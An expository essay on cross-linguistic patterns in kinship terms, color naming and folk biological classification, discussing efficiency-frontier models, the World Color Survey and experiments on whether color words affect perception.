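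Languages use very few of the logically possible systems of kinship terms. If the word for a sibling can depend on the sibling's sex, the speaker's sex and which of them is older, there are eight kinds of sibling and 4,140 ways to divide them among words. According to *Kin Against Kin*, Nerlove and Romney in 1967 found only 23 of these ways in a sample of 245 languages, and 15 of the 23 accounted for 95.5% of the sample.

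Whole systems are much less uniform, and Murdock's types describe them only roughly. Latin had separate words for a father's brother (*patruus*) and a mother's brother (*avunculus*), and separate words for their sons. Italian has merged the terms in both generations, using *zio* for the uncles and *cugino* for the cousins. But in a sample of 1,107 languages, Passmore and colleagues found that the system in one generation did not reliably predict the system in the other, and that mismatched systems were as common as matched ones. *The global recurrence and variability of kinship terminology structure* also concludes that six types are too few, and that languages of the same type sometimes share only a single feature.

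A few groupings seem to be absent from every language. *Kinbank* contains no language with a word that covers fathers and mothers' brothers but leaves out fathers' brothers. This supports universalists, although it rules out only a small share of the possible groupings.

Passmore and Jordan (2020), in *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology*, examined whether a language's history predicts its type of kinship terminology. They mapped the types used in 176 Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan societies onto language family trees. Related languages tended to share a type, most clearly in Austronesian and Uto-Aztecan, while Bantu societies may also have borrowed from their neighbors. But the three families did not change in the same way. In Bantu, the only well-supported change was from the Iroquois type to the Omaha type. Uto-Aztecan languages seem to have changed in both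 directions between the Iroquois and Hawaiian types.

Anthropologists have long expected marriage, descent and residence to shape kinship terms. If a man is expected to marry a cross-cousin, for instance, a word that distinguishes her from his sisters is useful. Passmore and Jordan ran 57 tests of such theories, and 19 supported them. No theory was supported in all three language families they studied. In Bantu, they found strong evidence that the Iroquois type of kinship terminology evolved together with a preference for cross-cousin marriage, but none of the Uto-Aztecan societies with that type practiced cross-cousin marriage.

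*Kinbank* reports a later test on 56 Bantu societies that found no link. That test used words for parents and their siblings, and counted every society that allowed cross-cousin marriage, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a link that depends on such choices can't explain much of the variation.

Passmore and Jordan blame their patchy results partly on Murdock's kinship types. Lozi, a language of Zambia, and Tongan both belong to his Hawaiian type, although Lozi speakers distinguish cousins by the cousin's sex and Tongan speakers by whether the cousin is the same sex as the speaker.

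### How Kemp and Regier measured efficiency

In 2012, the cognitive scientists Charles Kemp and Terry Regier proposed a way to compare kinship systems without sorting them into types. They suggested that a good system has to be simple, so that people can learn and remember it, and informative, so that a listener can tell which relative a speaker means. These aims conflict. A language with one word for all relatives would be very simple and almost useless, while one with a separate word for each relative would be precise but hard to learn.

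The study uses two family trees, one for a woman and one for a man, because in some languages men and women use different words for the same relative. The trees run from grandparents to grandchildren, leave out cousins, and contain 56 relatives. There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to divide 56 relatives among words. Murdock had collected complete systems of kinship terms for 487 languages, and 410 of them were distinct. The most common system occurred in six languages.

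Kemp and Regier measured simplicity by description length. Their primitives include features such as "female" and relations such as "parent of", and each rule builds a new concept from one or two others. One rule defines a mother as a female parent, and another defines a grandmother as the mother of a parent. Other rules reverse a relation, turning "mother's brother" into "child of a man's sister".

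The complexity of a kinship system is the smallest number of rules that defines all its terms. English needs 15 rules, while Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24 for 18 terms. In Northern Paiute, a grandparent and grandchild use the same word for each other, and men and women have different words for their grandchildren.

*Informativeness* is how well a listener can recover from a word what the speaker meant. Kemp and Regier measured the lack of it, in bits. If Alice says "my grandmother" and is equally likely to mean either one, her listener lacks one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In general, the cost of referring to relative *i* is

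cost of *i* = −log₂ (*pᵢ* ÷ the sum of *p* for all relatives who share *i*'s word),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the speaker needs to refer to *i*. The cost of the whole system is the average over all relatives, with each weighted by *pᵢ*. These probabilities describe *communicative need*, or how often speakers need to refer to each thing in a domain. Kemp and Regier estimated them from how often phrases like "my mother" and "my granddaughter" occur in large collections of English and German text, and used the same figures for every language.

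One system *dominates* another if it is better on one of the two measures and no worse on the other. The systems that no other system dominates make up the *efficient frontier*. None of them can become simpler without becoming less informative. Neither English nor Northern Paiute dominates the other, because English is simpler and Northern Paiute is more informative.

Kemp and Regier could not check all 10⁵⁵ systems, so they built about 71,000 possible categories from their primitives and sampled the systems that those categories could form. Most real languages fell near the frontier, both in this comparison and in a second one with some 830 million systems made entirely of categories that occur in at least three real languages. The second comparison is more demanding because it excludes absurd systems that any real language would outperform.

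Kemp and Regier also swapped parts of real kinship systems, for example by exchanging the pattern of words for grandparents with the pattern for grandchildren. The altered system was usually worse, and seldom better. The linguist Joseph Greenberg had already noticed that languages tend to make finer distinctions among close relatives than distant ones, and among older generations than younger ones. Vietnamese follows the second tendency, with *cháu* for all grandchildren but different words for grandmothers and grandfathers. On Kemp and Regier's account, people talk about their grandparents more than about their grandchildren, so precise words for grandparents are more useful.

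### An example with four siblings

To illustrate these measures, suppose a speaker has an elder brother, an elder sister, a younger brother and a younger sister, and mentions each equally often. Before hearing a kinship term, a listener needs two bits of information to identify which sibling the speaker means. We can measure the complexity of a system of terms by counting how many times its definitions use the two basic features, "elder" and "male". Using "not" doesn't add to the count.

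| Words for siblings | Bits carried | Bits lost | Features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Brothers / sisters | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Elder / younger | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Elder brother or younger sister / the rest | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Elder brother / elder sister / younger siblings | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A word for each | 2 | 0 | 8 |

English divides siblings by sex, while Indonesian divides them by relative age, into *kakak* (older) and *adik* (younger). Vietnamese uses three words, not counting longer phrases: *anh* (older brother), *chị* (older sister) and *em* (younger sibling).

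Each of the three systems with two words carries one bit of information and loses one. By this measure, English is no better than a language with one word for "elder brother or younger sister" and another for "elder sister or younger brother." The second language is worse only because its definitions are long. They use eight features, which would be enough to give each of the four siblings a separate word and lose no information.

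The four kinds of sibling (older brother, younger brother, older sister and younger sister) can be divided among words in fifteen ways, eight of which are on the efficiency frontier. Dividing them by sex is exactly as efficient as dividing them by age.

How often people need to mention each kind of sibling can break the tie. Suppose they mention elder siblings three times as often as younger ones. Dividing siblings by sex now loses only about 0.81 bits, because the listener can guess that the sibling is probably elder. Dividing by age still loses one bit, because the listener has to guess the sex. A community that talks mostly about elder siblings therefore does better to divide siblings by sex, at least if it has only two words for them.

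How simple a category seems also depends on the choice of primitives. The odd category in the table has the same structure as "proper" in the village, and a learner who had it as a primitive would find it simple. Few people are likely to have that primitive, but Lau Fijian *weka* raises the same issue in a real language. If the only primitives for sex are "male" and "female", *weka* means "a man's female sibling or a woman's male sibling", which mentions four features, but adding "opposite sex" as a primitive reduces these to one. An English-speaking researcher could easily leave that primitive out and conclude that Fijians use a needlessly complicated word.

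### Other reasons why languages might lie near the frontier

Kemp and Regier took all their primitives from earlier scholars' accounts of kinship. This was reasonable, but those scholars had developed their terms to describe real systems, which probably biased the comparison toward real systems over invented ones. The result would be more convincing if the primitives came from another source, such as experiments on how people learn invented family words.

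Levinson raised a different objection when the study appeared. Kinship systems may cluster in a small part of the space of possible systems because they largely descend from one another. If a few ancient systems happened to be efficient and their descendants changed slowly, we would see the same cluster today even without continuing pressure toward efficiency. Passmore and Jordan's finding that related languages share types makes this more plausible. It also means that the 487 languages provide far fewer than 487 independent tests.

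Descent probably can't be the whole explanation, though. Latin's words for uncles and cousins changed as it became Italian, which took well under two thousand years. If kinship systems can change that fast and nothing favored efficient ones, many languages should have moved off the frontier by now.

Passmore and Jordan argue that if kinship terms mainly reflected a cognitive pressure for simplicity, different language families should show more similar patterns of change. This is a fair objection to a theory based only on simplicity, but it is weaker against Kemp and Regier, because a language can stay efficient while becoming simpler or more informative along the frontier, or while replacing its system with an equally efficient one. Passmore and Jordan make a stronger point when they say that such pressures might explain why languages avoid most possible systems but not why they differ. Kemp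 and Regier mostly agree, and expect local customs to determine which efficient system a society uses.

### Four languages and a frontier that every system reaches

English and German texts are clearly a weak basis for estimating what people everywhere need to talk about. Le and colleagues made separate estimates for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases like "my mother" in each language. In their counts, English, Dutch and Spanish writers mention mothers and fathers about equally often, while Vietnamese writers mention mothers more than twice as often as fathers. This difference might reflect family life, but it might also come from the data, because the Vietnamese sample consists of web pages, the Spanish sample consists of news, and the researchers counted only northern Vietnamese words.

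Counting words is also a limited way to estimate need, because the estimate partly depends on the vocabulary it is supposed to help explain. English writers seldom say whether a brother is older or younger, so Le and colleagues divided the count for "brother" equally between the two.

They also replaced Kemp and Regier's measure of complexity. In their framework, the complexity of a system is the number of bits that a word carries, on average, about which relative the speaker means. They prove that

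*L* = *H* − *C* + *D*.

Here *H* is the number of bits a listener lacks before hearing a word, *C* is the complexity, and *L* is the loss after hearing the word. *D* measures how far the listener's guesses are from the best possible guesses, given how the speaker uses words. *D* can't be negative, so the lowest possible loss is *H* − *C*, and that line is their frontier.

For an ideal listener, *D* is zero and *L* equals *H* − *C* exactly. This holds for any naming system, so every system lies on the frontier if its listeners are ideal. In the table of siblings, the bits carried and the bits lost add up to two in every row, including the row for the odd system. They would still add up to two if speakers picked their words at random, because the words would carry no bits and the listener would lose both.

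In this framework, "optimal" describes the listener, not the way a language divides up relatives. Le and colleagues found that all four languages lay exactly on the frontier with ideal listeners and moved away from it as simulated listeners made more mistakes. Both results follow from the equation and would also hold for an invented language with absurd categories, so the paper can't provide evidence that real kinship systems are better than the alternatives. Readers who come to it from Kemp and Regier could easily take it as further evidence of this, although Le and colleagues say that a system can be optimal in their sense and still too ambiguous to be helpful.

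A language's position along the line is more informative. Vietnamese carried a smaller share of the information its words could carry than the three European languages did, despite its many words for aunts and uncles. Part of the reason may be that Vietnamese writers often call a son or daughter *con*, "child". Children come up about nine times as often as all aunts and uncles together in the Vietnamese counts, so leaving out a child's sex loses more information than all the detail about aunts and uncles can add.

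In the last part of their study, Le and colleagues had pairs of neural networks develop their own kinship terms. One network received a family tree and a target relative and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 128. The other received the tree and the symbol and had to pick the target from six candidates. After training the pairs on thousands of rounds, the researchers gave them a harder test with all 32 relatives as candidates.

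The networks began with a few vague symbols. As training went on, they used more symbols, lost less information and moved closer to the frontier. Nothing in the training rewarded simplicity, so Le and colleagues stopped training when the networks were about as accurate as human speakers would be. The networks clearly learned to communicate with each other, but their closeness to the frontier does not show that they grouped relatives as people do. A pair that used bizarre groups would score just as well if the listener had learned them.

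### Efficiency beyond kinship

Kinship is one application of what Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call the efficient communication hypothesis, which holds that the features word meanings share across languages are those found in languages on or near the frontier. The hypothesis has also been applied to words like "must" and "may", which express necessity or possibility about matters such as evidence or rules. English "must" expresses necessity in both "It must be raining" (evidence) and "You must upload your homework" (rules). No known language has a word that expresses necessity about evidence but possibility about rules. In a study of 27 languages, Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld found that real systems of such words were closer to the frontier than invented ones, and that no system on the frontier contained a word that combined meanings in this way.

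These results have held up under several changes to the models. The finding about indefinite pronouns held both when the description language had an extra operation and when speakers and listeners reasoned about each other's choices. The main results about "must" and "may" held under another measure of complexity. But models of adjectives like "tall" predict the right kinds of meaning only if speakers and listeners reason about each other rather than take words literally. So a researcher who tried only one version of a model could get the wrong answer about a class of words.

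Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also explain why complexity measured in bits misses so much. When each meaning always gets the same word, this measure depends only on how often speakers use each word, so sensible and strange categories score the same if speakers use them equally often. Researchers using the information bottleneck, a related framework common in work on color, avoid this by assuming that speakers may confuse the thing they mean with similar things, so that a word for a group of dissimilar items conveys less information. Le and colleagues dropped that assumption because people seldom confuse their relatives, but this left their model with no way to penalize strange categories.

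Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call most results of this kind "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a pressure could have produced what we see, but not that it did. For kinship, they leave open whether people represent the family tree independently of their words for relatives. If children learn to see relatives partly through those words, the tree that researchers treat as neutral may come more naturally to speakers of some languages than to others.

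### Choosing a point on the frontier

Choosing one system on the frontier as the best requires deciding how much weight to give simplicity. In the sibling example, suppose each feature mentioned counts as much as losing a quarter of a bit. The system that separates brothers from sisters and the one that separates elder from younger siblings then tie for best with a total score of 1.5, so setting a weight does not always single out one system. If each feature counts as much as only a tenth of a bit, the best system has a separate word for each sibling. Neither measure determines the weight, and communities may reasonably differ over it, because some have more use than others for knowing exactly which relative a speaker means.

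Kemp and Regier's findings are therefore good evidence that human kinship systems share constraints, but not that there is one best system. The 487 languages have 410 different systems, most of them near the frontier, so people have evidently found many good ways to name the same relatives.

Efficiency is a limited guide when people extend a concept to a new case. It gives them a reason to reject a single word that covers both elder brothers and younger sisters. But if a child is born from a donated egg, efficiency does not determine whether the donor's sister is the child's aunt. English speakers have to decide whether the donor counts as a mother. Vietnamese speakers who decide that she does must also ask whether the sister is older or younger than the donor.

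## Color terms across languages

Kinship terms group relatives, who are already separate individuals, but colors shade into one another, so speakers have to draw boundaries where there are no gaps. If local habit shapes concepts deeply, those boundaries should fall in quite different places from one language to another.

Paul Kay expected to find exactly that when he went to Tahiti in 1959 as a graduate student in anthropology, because his professors taught that each culture divided the spectrum arbitrarily. But he found Tahitian color words easy to learn, as Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language* recounts. Tahitian had one word, *ninamu*, for green and blue, and most of its other color words matched categories he already knew. His fellow anthropologist Brent Berlin had come across the same categories among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. (Linguists call a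 word for green and blue "grue", which has nothing to do with Goodman's "grue".)

### Berlin and Kay's eleven categories

To find out whether this was a coincidence, Berlin and Kay recruited speakers of 20 languages in the San Francisco Bay Area. They first asked for each language's *basic color terms*. Majid's *Comparing Lexicons Cross-Linguistically* lists the criteria for these. A basic term is a single, well-known word that applies to all sorts of objects, unlike "blond", and is not the name of a colored thing, unlike "aubergine". It also can't be a kind of another color, as "scarlet" is a kind of red. Each speaker then looked at a board of 329 colored chips and, for each term, marked all the chips it covered and picked the best example.

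In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic color terms from eleven universal categories: white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. They also thought that languages acquire these terms in a partly fixed order. In their sequence, a language with two terms separates light colors from dark ones. The third term is for red, the fourth and fifth are for green and yellow, and the sixth is for blue.

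Critics immediately attacked the sample. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, most were represented by a single speaker, and every speaker also knew English. The analysis was also a problem because Berlin and Kay judged by eye whether categories from different languages lined up, and people readily see clusters in randomly scattered points. The anthropologist John Lucy objected that it was the investigator who decided which color a category counted as.

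### The World Color Survey

Berlin, Kay and their colleagues responded with the World Color Survey, which they began in 1976. Kay and Cook, in *World Color Survey*, describe how linguist-missionaries collected color names in 110 unwritten languages from 45 language families. They tested an average of 24 speakers per language and looked for monolinguals. Fieldworkers showed each speaker 330 color chips one at a time, in a fixed shuffled order, and asked for a name. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, plus ten shades from white through gray to black. Each speaker then chose the best examples of each term from the full palette.

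In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) used these data to replace judgment by eye with a statistical test. They located the center of each color term in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space in which distances roughly match how different two colors look. For every term in every language, they measured the distance to the nearest term in each other language, then added up all these distances. A low total means terms from different languages cluster together.

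To estimate the total distance between languages' color terms expected by chance, Kay and Regier rotated each language's terms around the hue circle by a random amount, repeating this for the whole data set 1,000 times. Rotation keeps the spacing of terms within a language but destroys any alignment between languages. The real total was lower than all 1,000 totals from the rotated data. The World Color Survey's languages were also closer to Berlin and Kay's languages than expected by chance, even when Kay and Regier left out the three unwritten languages in the older sample.

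The centers of English color terms lie near where the centers of the world's color terms cluster. Speakers placed an average of 153 term centers on each of the eleven color chips at the center of an English term, and an average of 61 on each of the other chips. But the boundaries between terms vary a lot across languages. Most languages in the survey have one word for green and blue, and almost none have separate words for pink and orange. Karajá, a language of Brazil, has a single term for yellow, green and blue.

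The best examples of color terms, or *focal colors*, vary much less. Kay and Cook report that they cluster even more tightly than the centers of the terms, and close to the focal colors of English. Where languages had terms roughly equivalent to red, yellow, green and blue, the average focal colors differed slightly between languages, but much less than individual speakers' focal colors differed within a language.

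This is strong evidence that color naming is not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence for Berlin and Kay's original claim, because a random rotation is a weak baseline. Languages could cluster far more than chance and still differ in ways that matter to their speakers. Kay and Cook also acknowledge that a few languages violate the universal tendencies, although they think the languages critics had cited as counterexamples do not.

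### Compact categories and rotated palettes

In 2007 Terry Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed an explanation for the clustering. They suggested that a good system gives similar-looking colors the same name and different-looking colors different names. They scored systems on this basis and had a computer search for the highest-scoring ways to divide the palette into a given number of categories. The results resembled many of the real systems.

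They also compared real systems with rotated versions of themselves. The palette has 40 columns of hues, so shifting a language's whole pattern of names sideways one column at a time gives 39 alternatives. The colors people can see form an irregular solid, in which the most vivid yellows, for example, are much lighter than the most vivid blues. The position of the boundaries therefore affects the score, whereas in a perfectly symmetrical color space every rotated version would score the same. Most real systems scored better than their rotated versions.

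The explanation works less well for languages with many color terms. The 2007 study covered systems of up to six categories, while English and many other languages of industrialized societies have eleven. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) applied the same criterion to larger systems. The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria begin to matter as systems become more complex. If so, the shape of color space explains the coarse divisions better than the fine ones.

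### The information bottleneck

The 2007 score measures how good a system is for a given number of words, but it doesn't determine how many words a language should have. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, addressed both questions with the *information bottleneck*, a general theory of how to compress information while keeping the part that matters.

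In their model, a speaker has a meaning *M* in mind. This is not a single shade but a spread of probability over similar shades, because people are slightly uncertain about the colors they see. The speaker says a word *W*, and a listener uses it to work out the color itself, *U*. An efficient naming system makes this quantity as small as possible:

*F* = *I*(*M*; *W*) − *β* × *I*(*W*; *U*).

The first term is complexity as Le and colleagues measured it for kinship, in bits carried per word. It is the sum, over all meanings *m* and words *w*, of

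*p*(*m*) × *q*(*w*|*m*) × log₂ [*q*(*w*|*m*) ÷ *q*(*w*)],

where *p*(*m*) is how often speakers need to express *m*, *q*(*w*|*m*) is how likely they are to use *w* for it, and *q*(*w*) is how often they use *w* overall.

The second term, *I*(*W*; *U*), is the system's accuracy, the number of bits that a word gives the listener about the color itself. The parameter *β* is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth.

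Suppose there are only four shades, scarlet, crimson, teal and turquoise, and speakers need each equally often. When a speaker means scarlet, the color is scarlet with probability 3/4 and crimson with probability 1/4. When a speaker means crimson, these probabilities are swapped, and teal and turquoise are related in the same way.

| Words for the four shades | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
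|---|---|---|
| One word for all | 0 | 0 |
| Scarlet and crimson / teal and turquoise | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet and teal / crimson and turquoise | 1 | 0.19 |
| A word for each | 2 | 1.19 |

The two languages with two words are equally complex, but the one that groups scarlet with teal gives a listener less than a fifth as much information. A listener who hears its first word cannot tell whether the color is reddish or bluish, let alone the exact shade. Le and colleagues' model lacked this penalty for strange categories.

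The best of the four languages depends on *β*. When *β* is below 1, the language with one word for everything is best. Between 1 and about 5.3, the best is the language that separates reds from blue-greens, and above that it is the language with four words. The language that groups scarlet with teal is not the best at any value of *β*.

In the full model, too, the best system gains categories one by one as *β* rises from 1, until every chip has its own word. The best systems for all values of *β* form a single curve, the efficient frontier for color. Zaslavsky and colleagues found the value of *β* that suited each language best. The average was about 1.03, so accuracy counts only slightly more than complexity, and tiny differences in *β* correspond to quite different vocabularies. Agarabi, in Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, in Ivory Coast, each have six main color categories, but blue is well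 established in Dyimini, while Agarabi speakers often disagree about what to call it. Dyimini falls slightly further along the curve than Agarabi, and English falls further along than both.

If this is right, universalists can explain much of the variation as differences in how far languages have moved along a single path. The path roughly follows the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. However, the model predicts a yellow category at the earliest stage, and the simplest real systems don't have one.

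Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the rotation test with their own measure, and 93% of the languages did better than all 39 of their rotated versions. If the position of the boundaries made no difference, a language would do this only about one time in 40. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* describes a separate implementation of the model, in which the survey's languages again fell close to the frontier.

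The model depends on an assumption about how often people need to talk about each color. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the color names themselves, which might seem circular, but they checked the results on languages left out of the estimate. When they assumed instead that people need all colors equally often, the languages still appeared nearly as efficient, but the model's categories matched the real ones much less closely, with a dissimilarity score of 0.39 instead of 0.18. They also assumed that speakers of every language have the same needs, so the model cannot be used to test whether local needs explain the remaining differences.

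A color naming system can also be efficient without resembling human ones. Artificial systems made by placing smooth categories at random often lie closer to the efficiency frontier than real languages do. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, 2023) simulated neural networks that learned color names from earlier networks and also used them to communicate. The resulting systems were both efficient and similar to human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly. People may therefore use only some of the efficient systems because each generation has to learn its vocabulary from the last.

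### Different naming patterns within one language

Zaslavsky and colleagues represented each language by an average speaker, who may not resemble any real speaker. Suppose half the speakers of a language call a turquoise chip green and the other half call it blue. The average speaker will seem undecided about turquoise, although every real speaker is sure. Some of the soft boundaries the model explains may therefore come from averaging sharp boundaries that differ from person to person.

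Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, analyzed the survey's speakers individually and found that the naming patterns of 2,367 people fell into three to six types, called *motifs*. Each motif is a different system built from some of the same eleven color categories. For example, one has a single word for green and blue, while another has a word for each. The same motifs appear in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages have speakers who use different ones.

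A speaker may name colors more like a stranger on another continent than like a neighbor who speaks the same language. This is awkward for relativists, who would expect people who share a language to share its color categories. The recurrence of the same naming patterns, or motifs, across languages fits universalism, but universalists have to explain why people with similar eyes, living in the same village and using the same vocabulary, settle on different motifs.

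The differences also make communication worse. Lindsey and Brown (2016) concluded that color communication with these motifs is not optimal, even given the number of terms people use, because speakers disagree about which colors have names and where the boundaries are. This does not directly contradict Zaslavsky and colleagues, because their ideal listener knows how the average speaker uses each word, while a real listener has to understand individual speakers.

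The Hadza, a people of Tanzania who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, are an extreme case. Researchers asked them to name 23 colored tiles. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average person named only about half of them, and that "don't know" was the most common response. Each tile received about eight different names. Even so, 74% of the groups of tiles that a person gave the same name fell entirely within one of the supposedly universal categories. This is weaker evidence for universality than it seems, because people who name few tiles form small groups, which are less likely to cross a category boundary.

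### Usefulness and communicative need

How much people need to talk about a color may also affect how they name it. *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017) measured how well a listener could tell from a color's name which color chip a speaker meant. In all 110 languages of the World Color Survey, names worked better for warm colors (reds and yellows) than for cool ones (blues and greens). In a large collection of photographs, the objects people pick out also tended to have warm colors. Sky, water and leaves are mostly background, so people have less reason to tell one blue or green from another.

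People everywhere share this need, so it fits universalism well. Gibson and colleagues also argued that color is more useful in some societies than in others. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, were less likely than English speakers to mention color when describing familiar objects. Where every ripe banana is yellow, calling a banana yellow adds little to calling it ripe. But factories make cups and shirts that differ only in color, which gives people a reason to name it. The Tsimane' did use color words more for artificially colored objects than for natural ones.

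In their 2018 reply, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, Zaslavsky and colleagues give more weight to the shape of color space but agree that communicative need also has an effect. The two influences are hard to separate. People may talk more about red things because red is useful, but they may find red useful because it stands out to the human eye.

### Newer surveys and free naming

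If industrial goods encourage people to name colors, speakers in industrialized societies should have more color terms, and perhaps more similar ones. Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, with 2,280 online participants across 22 languages who named the 330 colors from the World Color Survey. Participants used 8.5 color terms on average, compared with 5.7 in the World Color Survey, by a measure that gives little weight to rare words. Their color systems were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

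Clear differences between languages remained, even among people who shared the same internet. Italian speakers divided the blues among *blu*, *azzurro* and *celeste*, while Vietnamese speakers used *xanh*, which covers green and blue, for more than 40% of the chips. The comparison with the older survey is rough because the newer participants viewed the chips on their own uncalibrated screens.

The number of color terms a study finds also depends heavily on its method. Niedermann and colleagues asked for a single everyday word. *Colour in Translation* describes a study that let speakers of five languages name colors without restriction. That study counted 47 "indispensable" color names in American English, 32 in British English and only 7 among the Himba of Namibia. The gap between the Himba and the other groups is probably real. But Americans and Britons speak the same language, so a difference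 of 15 names between them suggests that the counts depend on who takes part and how freely they answer.

Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues ran a free-naming experiment in May 2026 at a university in Almaty, Kazakhstan, reported in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026). They showed 92 people 18 samples of red, yellow and green, at three levels of saturation and two of brightness. Participants could answer in Kazakh, Russian or English and use any words they liked, and some wrote "tennis ball" or "a pig in Minecraft". They called the green samples green 66% of the time, the red samples red 46% of the time, and the yellow samples yellow 39% of the time.

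Toganas and colleagues conclude that green is a broader and more stable category than red or yellow. This ranking may well be right, but the percentages depend on how they sorted the answers. They counted "lime green" as green but excluded "lime" and *salatovyy*, the Russian word for a lettuce-like light green. Counting those answers as green would raise its score to 83%. They also pooled the three languages, with 71% of the answers in Russian and only 6% in Kazakh, so the experiment compares colors rather than languages. Naming did depend strongly on saturation, as people gave the expected name to 74% of the most saturated samples and 25% of the least saturated.

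### Whether color words change perception

Researchers tested whether the boundaries between color words affect what people see or remember, first with the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea and later with the Himba. Both peoples have five basic color terms, including one that covers both green and blue. The researchers showed people a color, then asked them to pick it out from a pair containing a slightly different color. English speakers found this easier when one color was green and the other blue. Nautilus reports that the Berinmo and Himba did not, although they could tell the shades apart just as well as anyone else. The Berinmo instead had an advantage at a boundary in their own language, where English speakers had none.

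Color words, or the habits that go with them, seem to affect memory for color. But someone who remembers a color's name can use it to choose between two chips later without seeing either chip differently. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tried to reduce the role of memory. Russian has no everyday word for blue in general, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Participants saw three blue squares together and had to decide quickly which of two matched the third. Russian speakers were faster when the two squares were on opposite sides of the border between *goluboy* and *siniy*, but English speakers showed no such advantage.

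According to Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See*, the advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial task. This suggests that they were silently using the words to make the comparison. If knowing Russian had permanently changed how their eyes and brains registered blue, a verbal distraction should have made little difference.

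In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) reported two new experiments using the same tasks and were more skeptical about how much language affects people's ability to tell colors apart. It seems safest to treat the effect as small and dependent on the task.

Some color boundaries also appear before children learn any color words. Babies tend to look longer at things that seem new to them. The psychologist Anna Franklin and her colleagues reported that after seeing lime green, babies looked longer at sea blue than at forest green. Language may therefore strengthen or override divisions that infants already make. Neither the infant studies nor the studies of Russian speakers support the old idea that people without a word for blue cannot see it as distinct.

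### What color chips leave out

A naming survey records only how people apply words to a particular set of samples, and people who name colors alike may still sort them or reason about them differently.

The samples also leave out most of the ways that colors vary. Nearly all the chips in the World Color Survey were as saturated as possible, and Jraissati and Douven (2018) point out in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* that this is true of most research on color naming. People in Almaty agreed much less about the duller samples, so the World Color Survey probably makes color naming look more consistent than it is in daily life.

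A more serious problem is that some color words may not be only about color. In 1955 the anthropologist Harold Conklin reported that the color words of the Hanunóo, in the Philippines, also distinguish fresh, moist things from dry ones. Hanunóo speakers would use their word for green for a piece of newly cut bamboo even when it was shiny brown, because it was wet. Kay and Cook say that later analyses found that Hanunóo fits the universal pattern, and it may well do so for the 330 painted chips used to test color naming. But those chips are all equally dry, so two people could agree about every chip and still disagree about the bamboo.

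Majid describes a broader worry that color may not be a separate domain in every language. A survey that varies only hue, lightness and saturation will find words that divide up those dimensions. The rule that a basic term must apply to all sorts of objects also limits which words count. The Himba have only five basic color terms but many words for the patterns on their cattle's hides, and the rule would exclude all of those words.

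### Why color is a favorable case for universalists

Color should be the strongest case for universalism, because most people have the same three types of light-sensitive cone cells. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* traces a widespread division of colors into two groups to the way these cells respond. People may differ more than this suggests, since *Culture and Cognition* cites evidence that color processing varies both within and between cultures. But the similarities are still much greater than they are for people's knowledge of trees or medicine, for example.

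Researchers also have a good map of which colors look alike to people. Both the 2007 model and the information bottleneck model use this map to predict how languages divide colors among words. Their results show that a shared sense of similarity can explain much of color naming, but the models assume that people share it and don't test for it. Nobody has a comparable map for causes of death, and a botanist and a carpenter might reasonably draw different maps for wood.

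People can infer less from color words than from most other words. A frog and a traffic light may both be green and have almost nothing else in common. People therefore have few reasons to change their color categories as they learn more about the world, whereas someone who learns that whales breathe air may stop calling them fish.

People everywhere have much the same taste receptors, but their languages group tastes differently. Majid reports that speakers of Aulua, in Vanuatu, use one word for sweet and salty and another for bitter and sour. In other Pacific languages, a single word covers salty, sour and bitter.

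## Classifying plants and animals across cultures

Someone who learns that an animal is a shark can predict how it breathes, what it eats and whether it is dangerous, which is far more than they could predict from learning that a thing is green. People everywhere need to make such predictions, but about very different plants and animals. Universalists maintain that people nevertheless divide living things at the same basic level. Researchers have tested this with naming surveys, sorting tasks and experiments on inference.

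### The ranks of folk classification

In 1973 Brent Berlin, who had recently studied color terms, and two colleagues proposed that people everywhere arrange plants and animals in the same few levels, or *ranks*. In *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (1998), the anthropologist Scott Atran describes these ranks as follows.

| Rank | Examples | Usual form of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | plant, animal | often no name |
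| Life form | tree, bird, fish | one word |
| Generic species | oak, robin, shark | one word |
| Folk specific | white oak, mountain robin | two parts |
| Folk varietal | swamp white oak | three parts |

The name of a plant or animal category is only a rough guide to its rank in a classification. English speakers, for example, use single words for tabbies and winesaps, although a tabby is a kind of cat and a winesap is a kind of apple tree.

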